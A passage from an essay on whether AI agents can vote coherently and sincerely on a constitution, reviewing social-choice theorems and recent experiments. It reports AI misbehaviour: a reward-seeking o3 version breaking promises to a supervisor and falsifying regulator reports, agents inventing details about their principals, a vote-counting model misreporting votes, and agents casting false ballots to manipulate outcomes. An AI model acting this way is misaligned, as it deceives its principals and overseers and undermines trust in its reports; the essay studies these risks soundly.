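Tests on narrower subjects gave similar results. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cycles in 3.8 to 12.7 percent of cases when eight models chose between films. Among the four larger models, the rankings from similarly worded questions had average correlations of 0.843 to 0.884, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On Buchanan and Foster's index of transitivity, where 1 means no cycles, the twelve models scored between 0.857 and 1. But the investments in their test differed only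 in expected return and risk, so a model could rank them with a simple formula that has no equivalent for charters.

### Order, wording and context

Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers. This is a common way to remove position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of where it appears, but it can also make a model look more consistent than it is.

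Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, kept the answers from the two orders separate. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, covering all 21 pairs of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical safety. Each model judged six sets of stories in both orders, which gave 60 sets of answers.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking, whereas coin tosses would fit one in about 1 set in 416. But the model followed a ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set of stories, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second-least serious in the other.

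Position bias alone can produce a perfectly consistent ranking. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the software presents the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C). The model's answers fit A>B>C. If the software reverses each pair, they fit C>B>A. Passing a transitivity test is therefore weak evidence of a preference unless the ranking stays the same when the options are reordered.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the stories and both orders of the options, four of the five models appeared to have a ranking, each with physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least serious. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. Some variation between stories is reasonable, since one betrayal can be worse than another, but the order of the options has no moral significance.

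A model might choose draft A over draft B 95 percent of the time when A is listed first and 15 percent of the time when B is. An agent that sees the ballot once will then mostly vote for whichever draft is listed first, even though the average across both orders, 55 percent for A, looks like a slight preference. A community can show each agent the drafts in every order and combine the answers, but the ranking is then partly a product of the software that combines them.

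All five models answered without reasoning first, so agents that deliberate before voting may do better. However, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that context still influenced models' choices when they could reason briefly before answering. The experiments collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, which faced the same choices with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

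When the models compared 15 countries on six traits, 37 percent of tests found a significant difference between two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive, so greater capability did not mean greater stability here. In a separate test with 50 outcomes, the models' broad priorities stayed the same, but their rankings of similar outcomes changed. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in two regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

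Models can rank very different outcomes consistently while their choices between similar ones depend on the setting, which helps reconcile the evidence. An agent might reliably prefer any of three charter drafts to a fourth that bans it from using computers, yet have no stable ranking of the three. This is a problem for voting because the drafts that reach a final vote are often similar.

A model's stated preferences can also depend on how the options are worded and ordered. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that seven models all changed their advice depending on whether the same odds were presented as gains or losses, and the effect persisted in the three models retested with conversational wording. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term benefits. The labels on the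 options had almost no effect on most models in the clearer cases, but some models changed their answer in more than 90 percent of cases when the options swapped places. An agent debating a charter could exploit such effects by choosing how to describe a clause or which draft to list first.

An unstable answer may also come from a question that forces a choice. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues offered the same model a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair of 11 countries. When they removed the midpoint, an unequal ranking reappeared.

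This result shows how a forced choice can turn a tie into an apparent preference. A ballot that doesn't allow ties may do the same to an agent with no preference between two drafts. The result doesn't show that GPT-4o's preferences are incoherent, because indifference among all 11 countries is a complete and transitive ranking in which every country is tied.

### Several rankings in one model

Inconsistent answers might also come from a model that has several rankings and uses a different one each time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, call this a "parliament of thoughts". A single agent would then resemble the group of three in the charter example. If agent 1 drew one of the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B at random for each question, it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3.

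The researchers first tested whether noise around one ranking could explain such cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time. If it has one ranking and its errors are independent, it should choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Seven models broke this pattern too often for noise to explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

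A statistical model with several rankings often predicted a language model's new choices better than one with a single ranking. On moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For some language models, several rankings were also needed to account for answers to questions about city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Those questions have correct answers, so conflicting values can't be the whole explanation.

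Wasson and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. A mixture of rankings could have produced the model's exact probabilities in only 13 of their 60 sets. The two teams used different standards, since a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly. They also tested different models.

The theorem applies to an agent's ranking if the agent samples it once at the start of a session and keeps it. An agent that samples a new ranking for each question may report its ranking accurately on the ballot but have a different one by the time the result comes in.

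### Forty constitutional assemblies

The assemblies that Ricaud and Galushko ran in April 2026 show how instructions, training and discussion affect agents that write a constitution. Each of the 40 sessions had five phases.

1. Five or six debaters each drafted three or four articles without seeing the others' work. A neutral Secretary, played by the same model, merged the proposals and removed the names.
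2. The debaters commented on the merged proposals, and the Secretary summarised where they agreed and disagreed.
3. Each debater made a final argument.
4. The Secretary wrote a constitution from the summary and the final arguments.
5. The debaters voted for or against every point, giving reasons, and the Secretary counted the votes.

The sessions produced 627 clauses and 3,447 votes. Six model families took part with the same instructions, so differences between them probably reflect training. Half of the clauses from Z-AI's model concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12 percent for GPT-OSS. All the families agreed on a core of protections, such as freedom from arbitrary termination, but this may be because the task called for rights and protections.

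The characters' instructions affected the votes in some model families but not in others. In half the sessions, one debater was the Hegemon, an authoritarian meant to oppose the others. Z-AI's Hegemon voted against 94 percent of the clauses, while Mistral's and Elephant Alpha's approved everything. The opening proposals from those two Hegemons were already cooperative, so the other agents had not persuaded them to cooperate. The Libertarian voted against 37.2 percent of clauses when Gemini played it, 3 percent when Mistral did, and none when Elephant Alpha did.

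A principal can't assume that an agent will vote as instructed. An agent that approves every clause also gives no information about how it ranks them. It might like them all, have a low threshold for approval, or tend to agree with whatever it reads.

The discussion changed the text modestly. Only about half of the final material closely resembled the opening proposals. To isolate the effect of debate, Ricaud and Galushko had other models write two constitutions for each session, one from the opening proposals alone and one from the comments and arguments. With the debate included, the share of clauses about non-discrimination rose from 4.2 to 6.9 percent, and the share about transparency fell from 14.3 to 11.5 percent. These shifts don't show that any agent changed its mind, since debaters may emphasise different points when arguing than when writing proposals.

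The Global Digital Rights Expert had far more influence than the other characters. It supplied 36 percent of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a debater, compared with about 15 percent for each of the others except the Hegemon. Ricaud and Galushko attribute this to the software, which ran the characters in alphabetical order of their file names and so put the Expert's proposals first in all 40 sessions. But the Expert was also one of only two characters with reference documents. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the researchers never shuffled the order of the proposals.

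The Secretary also reported some votes wrongly. Where its reports failed, the researchers recovered the votes from the debaters' messages. The theorem assumes that a fixed rule turns ballots into a result. A model that miscounts isn't applying the community's rule, so even agents with clear preferences and sincere ballots could end up with the wrong document. Ordinary software can count votes without this risk.

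### When an agent can't compare two drafts

The theorem is about voting rules, so no discovery about language models can make it false. Evidence about models can help show whether a particular agent has preferences that it could serve by manipulating a vote.

Suppose an agent prefers draft A to B, B to C and C to A. Whichever draft wins, the agent would rather have another, so it has no favourite for a dictatorial rule to adopt. If it were the charter's only author, it might rewrite the text forever, so giving one agent all the power makes a document stable only if that agent has a settled favourite.

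An agent may also have a partial ranking, in which it can't compare some of the drafts, which differs from being indifferent between them. If agent 1 were indifferent between A and C, adding an hour of its own computing time to A would make it prefer A. If it can't compare them, it may still not prefer A after that small improvement. Khan and colleagues' neutral answers could reflect indifference or an inability to compare, and a similar test that adds one life to one side could help tell which.

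Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic voting when aggregating partially ordered preferences*, extended the theorem to partial rankings. The voting rules they study can return several winners. A draft is at the top of an agent's ranking if the agent prefers no other draft to it. An agent that prefers A to B but can't compare C with either therefore has both A and C at the top. Pini and colleagues define three kinds of dictator, and the last column shows what each would allow for this agent.

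| Kind of dictator | Condition at every profile | Possible winners in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong dictator | The winners are exactly the agent's top drafts | A and C together |
| Dictator | Every winner is one of the agent's top drafts | A, C or both |
| Weak dictator | At least one winner is one of the agent's top drafts | Any set except B alone |

Pini and colleagues proved that if there are at least two agents and three drafts, and every possible set of winners occurs at some profile of preferences, a strategy-proof rule must have at least one weak dictator. A weak dictator may have very little power. If an agent can't compare any of the drafts, they all count as its top choices, so any result meets the condition for being a weak dictator.

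Pini and colleagues' definition of strategy-proofness is also demanding. Suppose agents 1 and 3 prefer C to A but can't compare B with either, agent 2 can't compare any of the drafts, and the rule returns every agent's top drafts. All three drafts win. If agent 2 submits C>A>B instead, A drops out and B stays, even though agent 2 ranked A above B. They count this as a failure of strategy-proofness, but agent 2 has no preference among the drafts and so hasn't clearly gained anything.

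Their theorem doesn't cover rules that always produce a single document, because such rules never return two or more winners. The original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is enough for those rules. A rule that accepts partial rankings must also accept complete ones, so the original theorem still applies whenever at least three drafts can win with complete rankings.

### Manipulation without preferences

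Dietrich and List define manipulability without preferences. Their voters have judgments, which are yes-or-no answers to a list of logically connected propositions. A voter can manipulate the result on a proposition if the group's answer differs from the voter's own and the voter could change the group's answer to match by submitting different judgments.

Suppose the charter will limit overnight jobs if the agents find both that these jobs slow everyone down and that agents would obey a limit. The agents vote on each finding, and the software works out whether to include the limit.

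| | Jobs slow everyone down | Agents would obey | Include the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes |

Agent 2 thinks the charter should not include the limit. If it votes against the finding that the jobs slow everyone down, the finding fails two to one and the limit stays out. The rule is therefore manipulable, and we can show this without knowing how agent 2 ranks the possible charters. Agent 2 may still have no reason to manipulate the vote, since it may care more about an accurate finding than about the limit.

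Dietrich and List proved that a rule offers no opportunities for manipulation exactly when the result on each proposition depends only on the votes on it, and extra support never turns a yes into a no. Majority voting on separate paragraphs meets both conditions. In the earlier example about borrowing computing time, agent 1 wanted both borrowing and repayment but gained by voting against borrowing when repayment was sure to fail. Dietrich and List's definition doesn't count this as manipulation, because the false vote didn't bring the result on either paragraph closer to agent 1's own answer. The vote helped only because of how agent 1 ranked the combinations.

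Their definition therefore leaves out some lies that would benefit the agent, but we can use it to study agents whose rankings are unknown or don't exist. The impossibility remains. If the propositions are connected closely enough, only a dictatorship can accept every consistent set of judgments, always give a consistent result, let each proposition pass or fail, and offer no opportunities for manipulation.

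The agents still need judgments that exist apart from their ballots. If a model's yes or no answer depends on how the software lists the options, the model has neither a judgment nor a ranking to misreport.

### Documents that change their voters

Even an agent with a clear ranking may not keep that ranking once the community adopts a constitution. Agents usually read the constitution in their prompts, and developers can also train models on it. It may then change what the agents want and how they vote on the next amendment.

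Suppose the three agents' original rankings are A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, which form a majority cycle. Suppose also that when an agent reads a charter in its prompt, it moves that charter up one place in its ranking, unless the charter is already first.

| Charter in force | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Votes to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A>B>C | B>A>C | A>C>B | 2–1 against B, 3–0 against C |
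| B | B>A>C | B>C>A | C>B>A | 3–0 against A, 2–1 against C |
| C | A>C>B | C>B>A | C>A>B | 2–1 against A, 3–0 against B |

All three drafts are stable only because of this effect, and the community keeps whichever it adopts first. That draft survives without a supermajority requirement because it has changed the voters' preferences.

The effect can also make a manipulation permanent. In the first plurality vote on the charter, agent 2 submitted C>B>A instead of its true ranking, B>C>A, and C won. Once C is in force, agent 2's true ranking becomes C>B>A, which matches the ballot it submitted. A later survey of the agents' preferences will find real majority support for C.

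Adopting a document can also lead voters to prefer a different one. If a majority always comes to prefer whichever of two drafts is not in force, the community will switch between them forever. If preferences were fixed, a majority cycle would need at least three drafts.

How strongly a constitution affects the agents that live under it is an empirical question. Trhlik and colleagues changed models' choices with two lines describing a writing task, and Buchanan and Foster changed a model's attitude to risk through training. Mazeika and colleagues proposed a method for rewriting a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizen assembly, and report that it reduced political bias. Ricaud and Galushko's sessions ended with the vote, so their results can't show whether agents would have come to prefer the constitutions they had just written.

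Agents might take such changes into account when they vote. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models rated major reversals lower. An agent with such preferences might like the rules in a draft but oppose it because of how it would change what the agent later wants. The study doesn't show that models would resist retraining.

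The constitutions in Ricaud and Galushko's sessions would leave plenty of room for such changes. Of the 49 clauses on self-modification, 41 made it a right, and one extended this right to an agent's "value-alignment parameters". In 35 of the 40 sessions, the rules required an agent's consent to modification, but no clause addressed whether consent given before a rewrite still binds the agent afterwards. The same question arises when a community counts old votes from agents it has since retrained.

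AI models are already consulted on one real document, although they do not vote on it. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trains them on a constitution that describes the character and values it hopes they will have. Several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases wrote first versions of passages. Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse these values after reflection and asks to hear about any disagreement. Anthropic also suggests that a model may eventually contribute to the document while training on it.

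If a model endorses a text after training on it, the text may have persuaded it, or the training may have produced the endorsement directly. When a constitution appears only in the prompt, researchers can remove it and ask the agents again. If their old disagreements return, the document was stable only while they were reading it. When the agents have been trained on the constitution, researchers instead need a comparison model that never learned it. Such models may become hard to find. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution and discussion of it will spread through later models' training data, and that there is no clean way to filter them out.

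## Whether AI agents report their preferences sincerely

When the voting rule lets an agent with a settled ranking of the drafts gain from a false ballot, the agent will cast one only if it can find that ballot and is willing to use it. This distinction matters to a community that has seen only sincere votes, because an agent that missed its opportunities may start to lie once it becomes more capable, while an agent that saw them and declined is more likely to keep voting sincerely.

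### The ability to find a useful lie

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, for strategic voting by language models. Each problem gives a model a ranking to treat as its own, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. The model submits a ballot, and software compares the result with that of every other ballot the model could have cast. There are at most five options, and therefore at most 120 rankings, so the software can check them all and nobody has to judge the model's explanation.

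The benchmark contains 600 elections under five rules: plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule, which gives an option one point for each head-to-head win and half a point for each tie. There are 40 elections for each combination of rule and number of options (three, four or five), and the model's voter can gain from a false ballot in half of them.

The plurality vote on the charter is an example of how the scoring works. Agent 2's true ranking is B>C>A, the other agents vote sincerely, and ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically.

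| Agent 2's ballot | Winner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B>C>A | A | Sincere |
| B>A>C | A | Near miss |
| A>B>C or A>C>B | A | Near miss |
| C>A>B or C>B>A | C | Successful manipulation |

A false ballot is a near miss if it gains the agent nothing but a different false ballot would have helped. If no false ballot could have helped, casting one counts as a "false manipulation". The software also records invalid ballots and whether a successful manipulation got the best result available.

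Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a study that calls for 9,600 responses from four language models, but their paper reports only baselines and no scores for the models. A voter that is always sincere finds none of the manipulations, and the search program finds all of them. A voter that picks its ballot at random succeeds in 22 percent of the elections where manipulation is possible, ranging from 13 percent under the Borda count to 30 percent under instant runoff. A model that succeeded 20 percent of the time would therefore show no strategic skill.

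The benchmark counts some harmless ballots as false, so future scores will need careful reading. Under plurality, an agent that prefers B>C>A but submits B>A>C is scored as a near miss, even though the two ballots have the same effect. Under approval voting with three options, the benchmark counts a ballot as sincere only if it approves the agent's top two, so an agent that approves only its favourite is counted as voting falsely even though it has misstated nothing.

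The scores will also reflect a model's ability more than its disposition, because all four prompts hint at how it should vote. Two tell the model to get the best winner it can, one tells it to vote according to its true preferences, and one reminds it that honest voting is important.

An agent that can run code and see all the other ballots can easily do an exhaustive search, but in most real votes an agent will know less. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) studied how well a learner can vote strategically with partial information. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to manipulate eight voting rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options.

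Each network received one voter's utilities and a summary of everyone's preferences, such as the number of first places for each option or the winner of each head-to-head majority vote. It then submitted a ranking as its ballot. The networks were trained to submit a ballot that gave the voter the highest expected utility. Holliday and colleagues measured how much the voter gained on average compared with voting sincerely.

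Larger networks that knew only the head-to-head winners could gain by voting insincerely under all eight rules, in two of the three ways the researchers generated preferences. The size of the gain varied greatly. Even fairly small networks learned to exploit the Borda count. Networks with limited information had difficulty manipulating instant runoff, although a voter with full information and unlimited computing power could gain quite a lot by doing so.

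The least manipulable rules overall were Minimax (also called maximin) and Split Cycle. Split Cycle disregards the narrowest majority in each cycle and picks the options that remain unbeaten. When voters and options were points on a plane and voters preferred closer options, even the best networks couldn't gain by misreporting their preferences under either rule.

In these results, when there are many voters and few options, a lie has the effect of far fewer extra votes under the Borda count than under maximin, but a useful lie is much easier to find under Borda. A community that expects its agents to have poor information might therefore accept the larger effect of a lie under maximin. It probably shouldn't if it publishes every ballot, because agents could use the ballots to work out which lie would help them.

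How well agents can manipulate a vote also depends on the kind of information they have. With six options, counts of first places were almost useless except for manipulating plurality. A community that holds a practice vote could therefore publish these counts without helping strategic agents much, provided that the final vote uses another rule and there are enough drafts. Publishing the head-to-head results would help them far more.

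Nanson's rule repeatedly eliminates options with below-average Borda scores. Manipulating it is NP-hard when the number of options can grow, but the networks also learned to profit from doing so. As the number of options rose from three to six, however, they captured a smaller share of what a fully informed voter could have gained.

All the other voters in these elections were sincere, so the networks never had to anticipate another manipulator. More importantly, Holliday and colleagues trained the networks to gain from manipulation. The experiments show that a learner can find useful lies from a rough summary of the other voters' preferences, but they don't show that a language model trained for other purposes would look for such lies.

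### Evidence about disposition

Researchers need to know an agent's true ranking to tell whether it is sincere. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) could check this in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* because they studied markets in which each applicant's true ranking of employers or schools is known. Their agents submitted rankings, and software assigned the places.

Under deferred acceptance, applicants apply in order of preference, and each employer holds its best applicant so far until no more applications arrive. No applicant can gain by misreporting. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that voters can rank the outcomes in any order, because applicants care only about their own place in the overall assignment. People often misreport anyway. In one experiment that Hoshino and colleagues cite, only 45 to 55 percent of human subjects were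 truthful under deferred acceptance, compared with 65 to 70 percent under an adjusted version that is not strategy-proof.

Language-model agents were truthful substantially more often than people under both procedures. But incentives alone didn't explain their truthfulness. Top trading cycles, another strategy-proof procedure, has applicants exchange their priorities, and it did not always produce more truthful reports than the adjusted version of deferred acceptance.

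This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agents would report truthfully when lying would benefit them. Under the adjusted procedure, an applicant that sees only the result can't be certain that a false report would have served it better. An agent may therefore be truthful there because it has principles, because it sees no safe way to gain by lying, or because listing the options in the order given is easiest.

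Simulations of lawmaking are more like votes on a constitution but provide less evidence about sincerity. In *NomicLaw*, agents built on ten open models proposed rules for legal dilemmas about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. Each agent voted for one proposal per round and could vote for its own. An agent received ten points if its proposal won, and agents received five points each if the vote was undecided.

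In groups of ten different models, agents cast between 3 percent (Gemma 3) and 44 percent (Llama 3) of their votes for their own proposals. In groups of five copies of one model, the share reached 87 percent, for Llama 2. The paper attributes such differences to the diversity of the models, but the groups also differed in size. An agent voting at random would choose its own proposal 10 percent of the time in a group of ten and 20 percent of the time in a group of five. The next table compares two other patterns with random voting.

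| | Ten different models | If votes were random | Five copies of one model | If votes were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent returns a vote it received in the last round | 16% | About 10% | 45% | About 20% |
| Agent votes for a different agent than in the last round | 72% | 90% | 43% | 80% |

Group size explains part of the difference, but agents in same-model groups still returned votes and repeated their choices far more often than they would by chance.

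*NomicLaw* can't show whether any particular vote was sincere, even when agents return each other's votes in what may look like bargaining. The agents had no assigned preferences apart from the points. If an agent cares only about points, it wants its own rule to win, so a vote for another agent's rule is insincere and may be an attempt to earn a vote in return, but if it cares about good law, the same vote may be sincere. The agents' explanations of their votes don't settle the question, because a strategic voter can also give a respectable reason.

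The experiment by Niranjani and colleagues has a similar gap. In 30 runs, the agents never proposed that members pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to impose sanctions on its own members.

The agents' constitutions fit that explanation poorly. In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents adopted penalties, such as a 5 percent cut in the share of anyone who contributed too little. They wrote these penalties as if the system would apply them automatically, although no software did. They never proposed a penalty that one member would have to pay to impose on another. Ten of the runs took place in a trading game that had no action for punishing anyone.

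The agents may have disliked such punishment, failed to think of it, or hoped that another agent would propose it. The researchers gave the agents no ranking of the rules, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Failing to propose a rule is also different from voting insincerely. The votes are hard to interpret as well. The prompt asked whether each amendment would improve the society's stability and cooperation, but the game eliminated the agent that was doing worst every ten turns. An agent that voted for a rule that endangered it may have been answering the question in the prompt rather than hiding a preference.

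A better test would give each agent a ranking and a reason to care about it, such as a payoff for each draft. It would use a neutral prompt and elections in which a search has confirmed that a false ballot gets the agent a better result than a sincere one. Afterwards, the researchers could ask the agent which ballot would have served it best. If the agent can identify the false ballot but voted sincerely, its vote reflects its disposition. If it can't, it may have voted sincerely only because it couldn't work out how to gain from a false ballot.

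### Training for honesty and training for results

Developers can train agents to fill in ballots honestly by assigning an agent a ranking and penalising any difference between that ranking and its ballot. This works only because the developers chose the ranking. When an agent votes on its own preferences, developers have nothing reliable to compare the ballot with, so they have to hope that training on assigned rankings also makes the agent report its own preferences honestly.

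Honesty leads an agent to vote sincerely only if the agent also treats its ballot as a statement of its preferences. A model that never lies in conversation might treat a ranking as a move in a game, especially if the instructions allow it to submit any valid ballot. A community could reduce this ambiguity by having each agent declare that its ranking describes its actual preferences.

Training on results can push an agent towards false ballots even if nobody intends it. Suppose developers reward agent 2 with two points when its first choice wins, one when its second choice wins and none otherwise. In the plurality vote on the charter, the sincere ballot gets no points and the false one gets one point. Over thousands of such votes, training will favour the false ballot. A penalty of more than one point for false ballots would reverse this, but the agent might learn only that false ballots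 are penalised when somebody checks them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in coding tasks. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave alike, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

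To separate them, the researchers changed what models believed. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents claiming the reverse. They then gave each copy a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. The table shows the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

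| | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model kept its promise more often than the early version when it had learned that honesty scored well. When it had learned the opposite, it broke the promise more than twice as often as the early version did. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator. The model also sided with the grader more on harmless matters of coding style as training went on, although the increase was small or uncertain in some kinds of task.

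An agent like the late version could vote sincerely when it believes someone is checking its ballots for honesty, and manipulate the vote when it believes only the outcome counts. Sincere voting in audited elections would then be poor evidence of sincere voting in unaudited ones. More training against false ballots might not solve this. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

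The evidence about voting is indirect, because promising not to use a tool differs from ranking drafts, and developers normally add safety training before they release a model. The results do show that outcome-based training can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects to be rewarded for. Developers who want agents to vote sincerely should therefore avoid rewarding them for winning votes and test them under different beliefs about what the grader will reward.

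### Honest agents and strategic principals

Even if training for honesty succeeds completely and every agent submits exactly the ranking its principal gives it, a principal can still manipulate the vote. Agent 2's principal prefers B to C and C to A. If the principal reports C>B>A to the agent, the agent submits that ranking and C wins instead of A. The outcome is the same as when agent 2 manipulated the vote itself, although here the agent has not lied.

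The same argument works for other voting rules. Together, the agents and the voting rule form a procedure that turns the principals' instructions into a draft. Gibbard's general theorem covers such procedures whatever form the instructions take, whether a ranking, answers to a questionnaire or an essay about the principal's values. Where the theorem's premises hold, either one principal can force any of the drafts, or some principal could have a ranking of the drafts for which the best instruction depends on what the others do.

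When agents pass on their principals' complete rankings unchanged, the principals have the same opportunities to manipulate the vote as if they voted themselves. If the rule is strategy-proof, as the median rule is for single-peaked preferences, the principals have no reason to mislead such agents in a single vote.

Making an agent more strategic, so that its principal can tell it the truth and let it work out the best ballot, doesn't always solve the problem. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows why. It studies users whose software agents play the same game repeatedly, adjusting until no single fixed action would have served the user's declared interests better. Each agent responds well to the others but doesn't account for how its own behaviour changes what they do.

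In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output, and each pays 1/2 to produce a unit. If both tell their agents the truth, each agent produces 1/6 of a unit and earns its firm 1/36. Suppose firm 1 instead tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8. Its agent then produces 1/4, the other firm's agent cuts its output to 1/8, and firm 1's earnings rise to 1/32. If both firms understate their costs to their agents, they reach an equilibrium in which each declares a cost of 2/5 and earns only 1/50.

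Kolumbus and Nisan also report that users can gain by misleading their agents in repeated second-price auctions, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. In a single such auction, bidding one's true value is always best. A strategy-proof voting rule might lose its guarantee in a similar way if agents learn from one another over many votes. Their results concern markets and simple games, so someone would have to test whether this happens when agents vote on amendments to a constitution.

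If the agents' answers vary from run to run, the principals face a procedure that involves chance even when the voting rule does not, because the agents are part of that procedure. Gibbard's theorem for rules with chance then applies instead of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The variation makes it riskier to give an agent a false instruction, but it also makes true instructions less reliable.

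Delegation also makes manipulation harder to detect. An agent that plans a false ballot may reveal the plan in its written reasoning, but if the principal plans it, the agent's records will show only that the agent honestly followed its instructions. The principal needs no special skill, since it can have a second model calculate which ranking to give the agent.

An agent that knows its principal well might notice that the ranking it has been told to submit doesn't match the principal's preferences. If it obeys, it knowingly submits a false ranking. If it instead submits the ranking it believes the principal wants, the principal loses control of the vote. Even then, the principal could influence the agent's beliefs, for example by complaining about a draft for weeks before the vote.

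### Agents that spent a community's money

The June 2026 trial in Healdsburg shows how loosely agents and their principals can be connected. Kosters and colleagues, who helped to organise the trial, report that 239 agents took part. On a forum that one resident had built, agents representing the participants wrote 469 posts and worked on a living constitution.

The binding decisions concerned a fund of $10,000. Residents created 82 AI personas, called Sims, and could give each one values, a speaking style and a constitution. In each of ten rounds, the Sims evaluated the proposals independently. Each Sim wrote out its reasons and drew a curve showing how much additional value it expected from further funding. Software combined the curves to allocate $1,000 per round. There were 35 proposals in all, and the funded projects included filament for 3D printers, a sauna and a study of trauma imaging.

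The principals did not confirm the final allocation before it was recorded. One said that their Sim "did vote pretty much how I would have", and another was fond of theirs but corrected one of its votes. Two comments can't show how well 82 Sims represented their principals, and Kosters and colleagues leave that question to future trials. Agents elsewhere in the village invented personal details and attributed made-up ideas to the people they served. If a Sim reported something its principal didn't believe, it could have been following a false instruction or making something up, and no one could tell which from the allocation alone.

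A principal could have had a reason to give false instructions. Suppose a resident wanted both the sauna and the filament but expected other Sims to support the filament anyway. The resident could have written a constitution that valued only the sauna, hoping to direct more of the money there. Whether this would have worked depends on how the software combined the curves. Kosters and colleagues report no such case. However, about 20 residents wrote policies for how their agents should negotiate introductions to other people, which the organisers had not explicitly suggested. This shows that some principals will put effort into their agents' instructions when they expect to benefit.

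Gibbard's theorem doesn't automatically apply to a fund like this one, because most people's preferences about budgets follow some pattern. But if residents may hold any continuous and convex preferences, Zhou's theorem likewise implies that, for budgets with three or more items, only a dictatorial procedure would remove every reason to give false instructions.

Kosters and colleagues want people to be able to authorise, inspect, correct and withdraw decisions that agents make in their name. Asking principals to confirm their agents' ballots would catch invented preferences, but when they are asked affects their opportunities to manipulate the vote. If the community shows the principals a provisional result and then accepts corrections, agent 2's principal will see that draft A is about to win and can submit C>B>A as a correction. Showing each principal only their own agent's ballot, before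 the count, would let them fix the agent's mistakes without learning how the others voted.

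## Identical copies and agents that vote together

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem treats manipulation as a change to one ballot while all the others stay the same. AI agents can manipulate a vote with many ballots at once, because an operator can start a hundred copies of an agent in minutes, and separate agents can agree on their ballots in advance.

### When every voter is a copy

Suppose ten agents run on the same model with the same instructions, and all of them rank the drafts A>B>C. A wins under plurality rule, the Borda count or any other rule that respects unanimity, and no agent can gain from a false ballot because each already has its favourite. This agreement does not make the rule strategy-proof, which would require that no agent could gain from a false ballot whatever the agents' preferences were.

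Whoever trained the model or wrote the prompt then controls the document. That person is not a dictator in the theorem's sense, because a dictator must be one of the voters. No agent is a dictator either, since B would win a plurality vote if nine of them preferred it. The theorem takes the voters' preferences as given, but the person who trained or prompted the model can shape them, so a rule that treats all voters equally does not protect against that influence.

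*Emergence World*, the simulated town whose agents vote in a town hall, shows how much agents running the same model agree. Akkil and colleagues ran five versions of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents and a 70 percent approval rule. In four versions all the agents used one model, and in the fifth they used a mixture of models. The ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, with 98 percent of those votes in favour, and added 32 articles to their constitution.

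These agents had different roles, including a mediator instructed to force disagreement when others agreed too easily. All of them had instructions in their prompt not to vote for everything, and their initial constitution required independent judgment.

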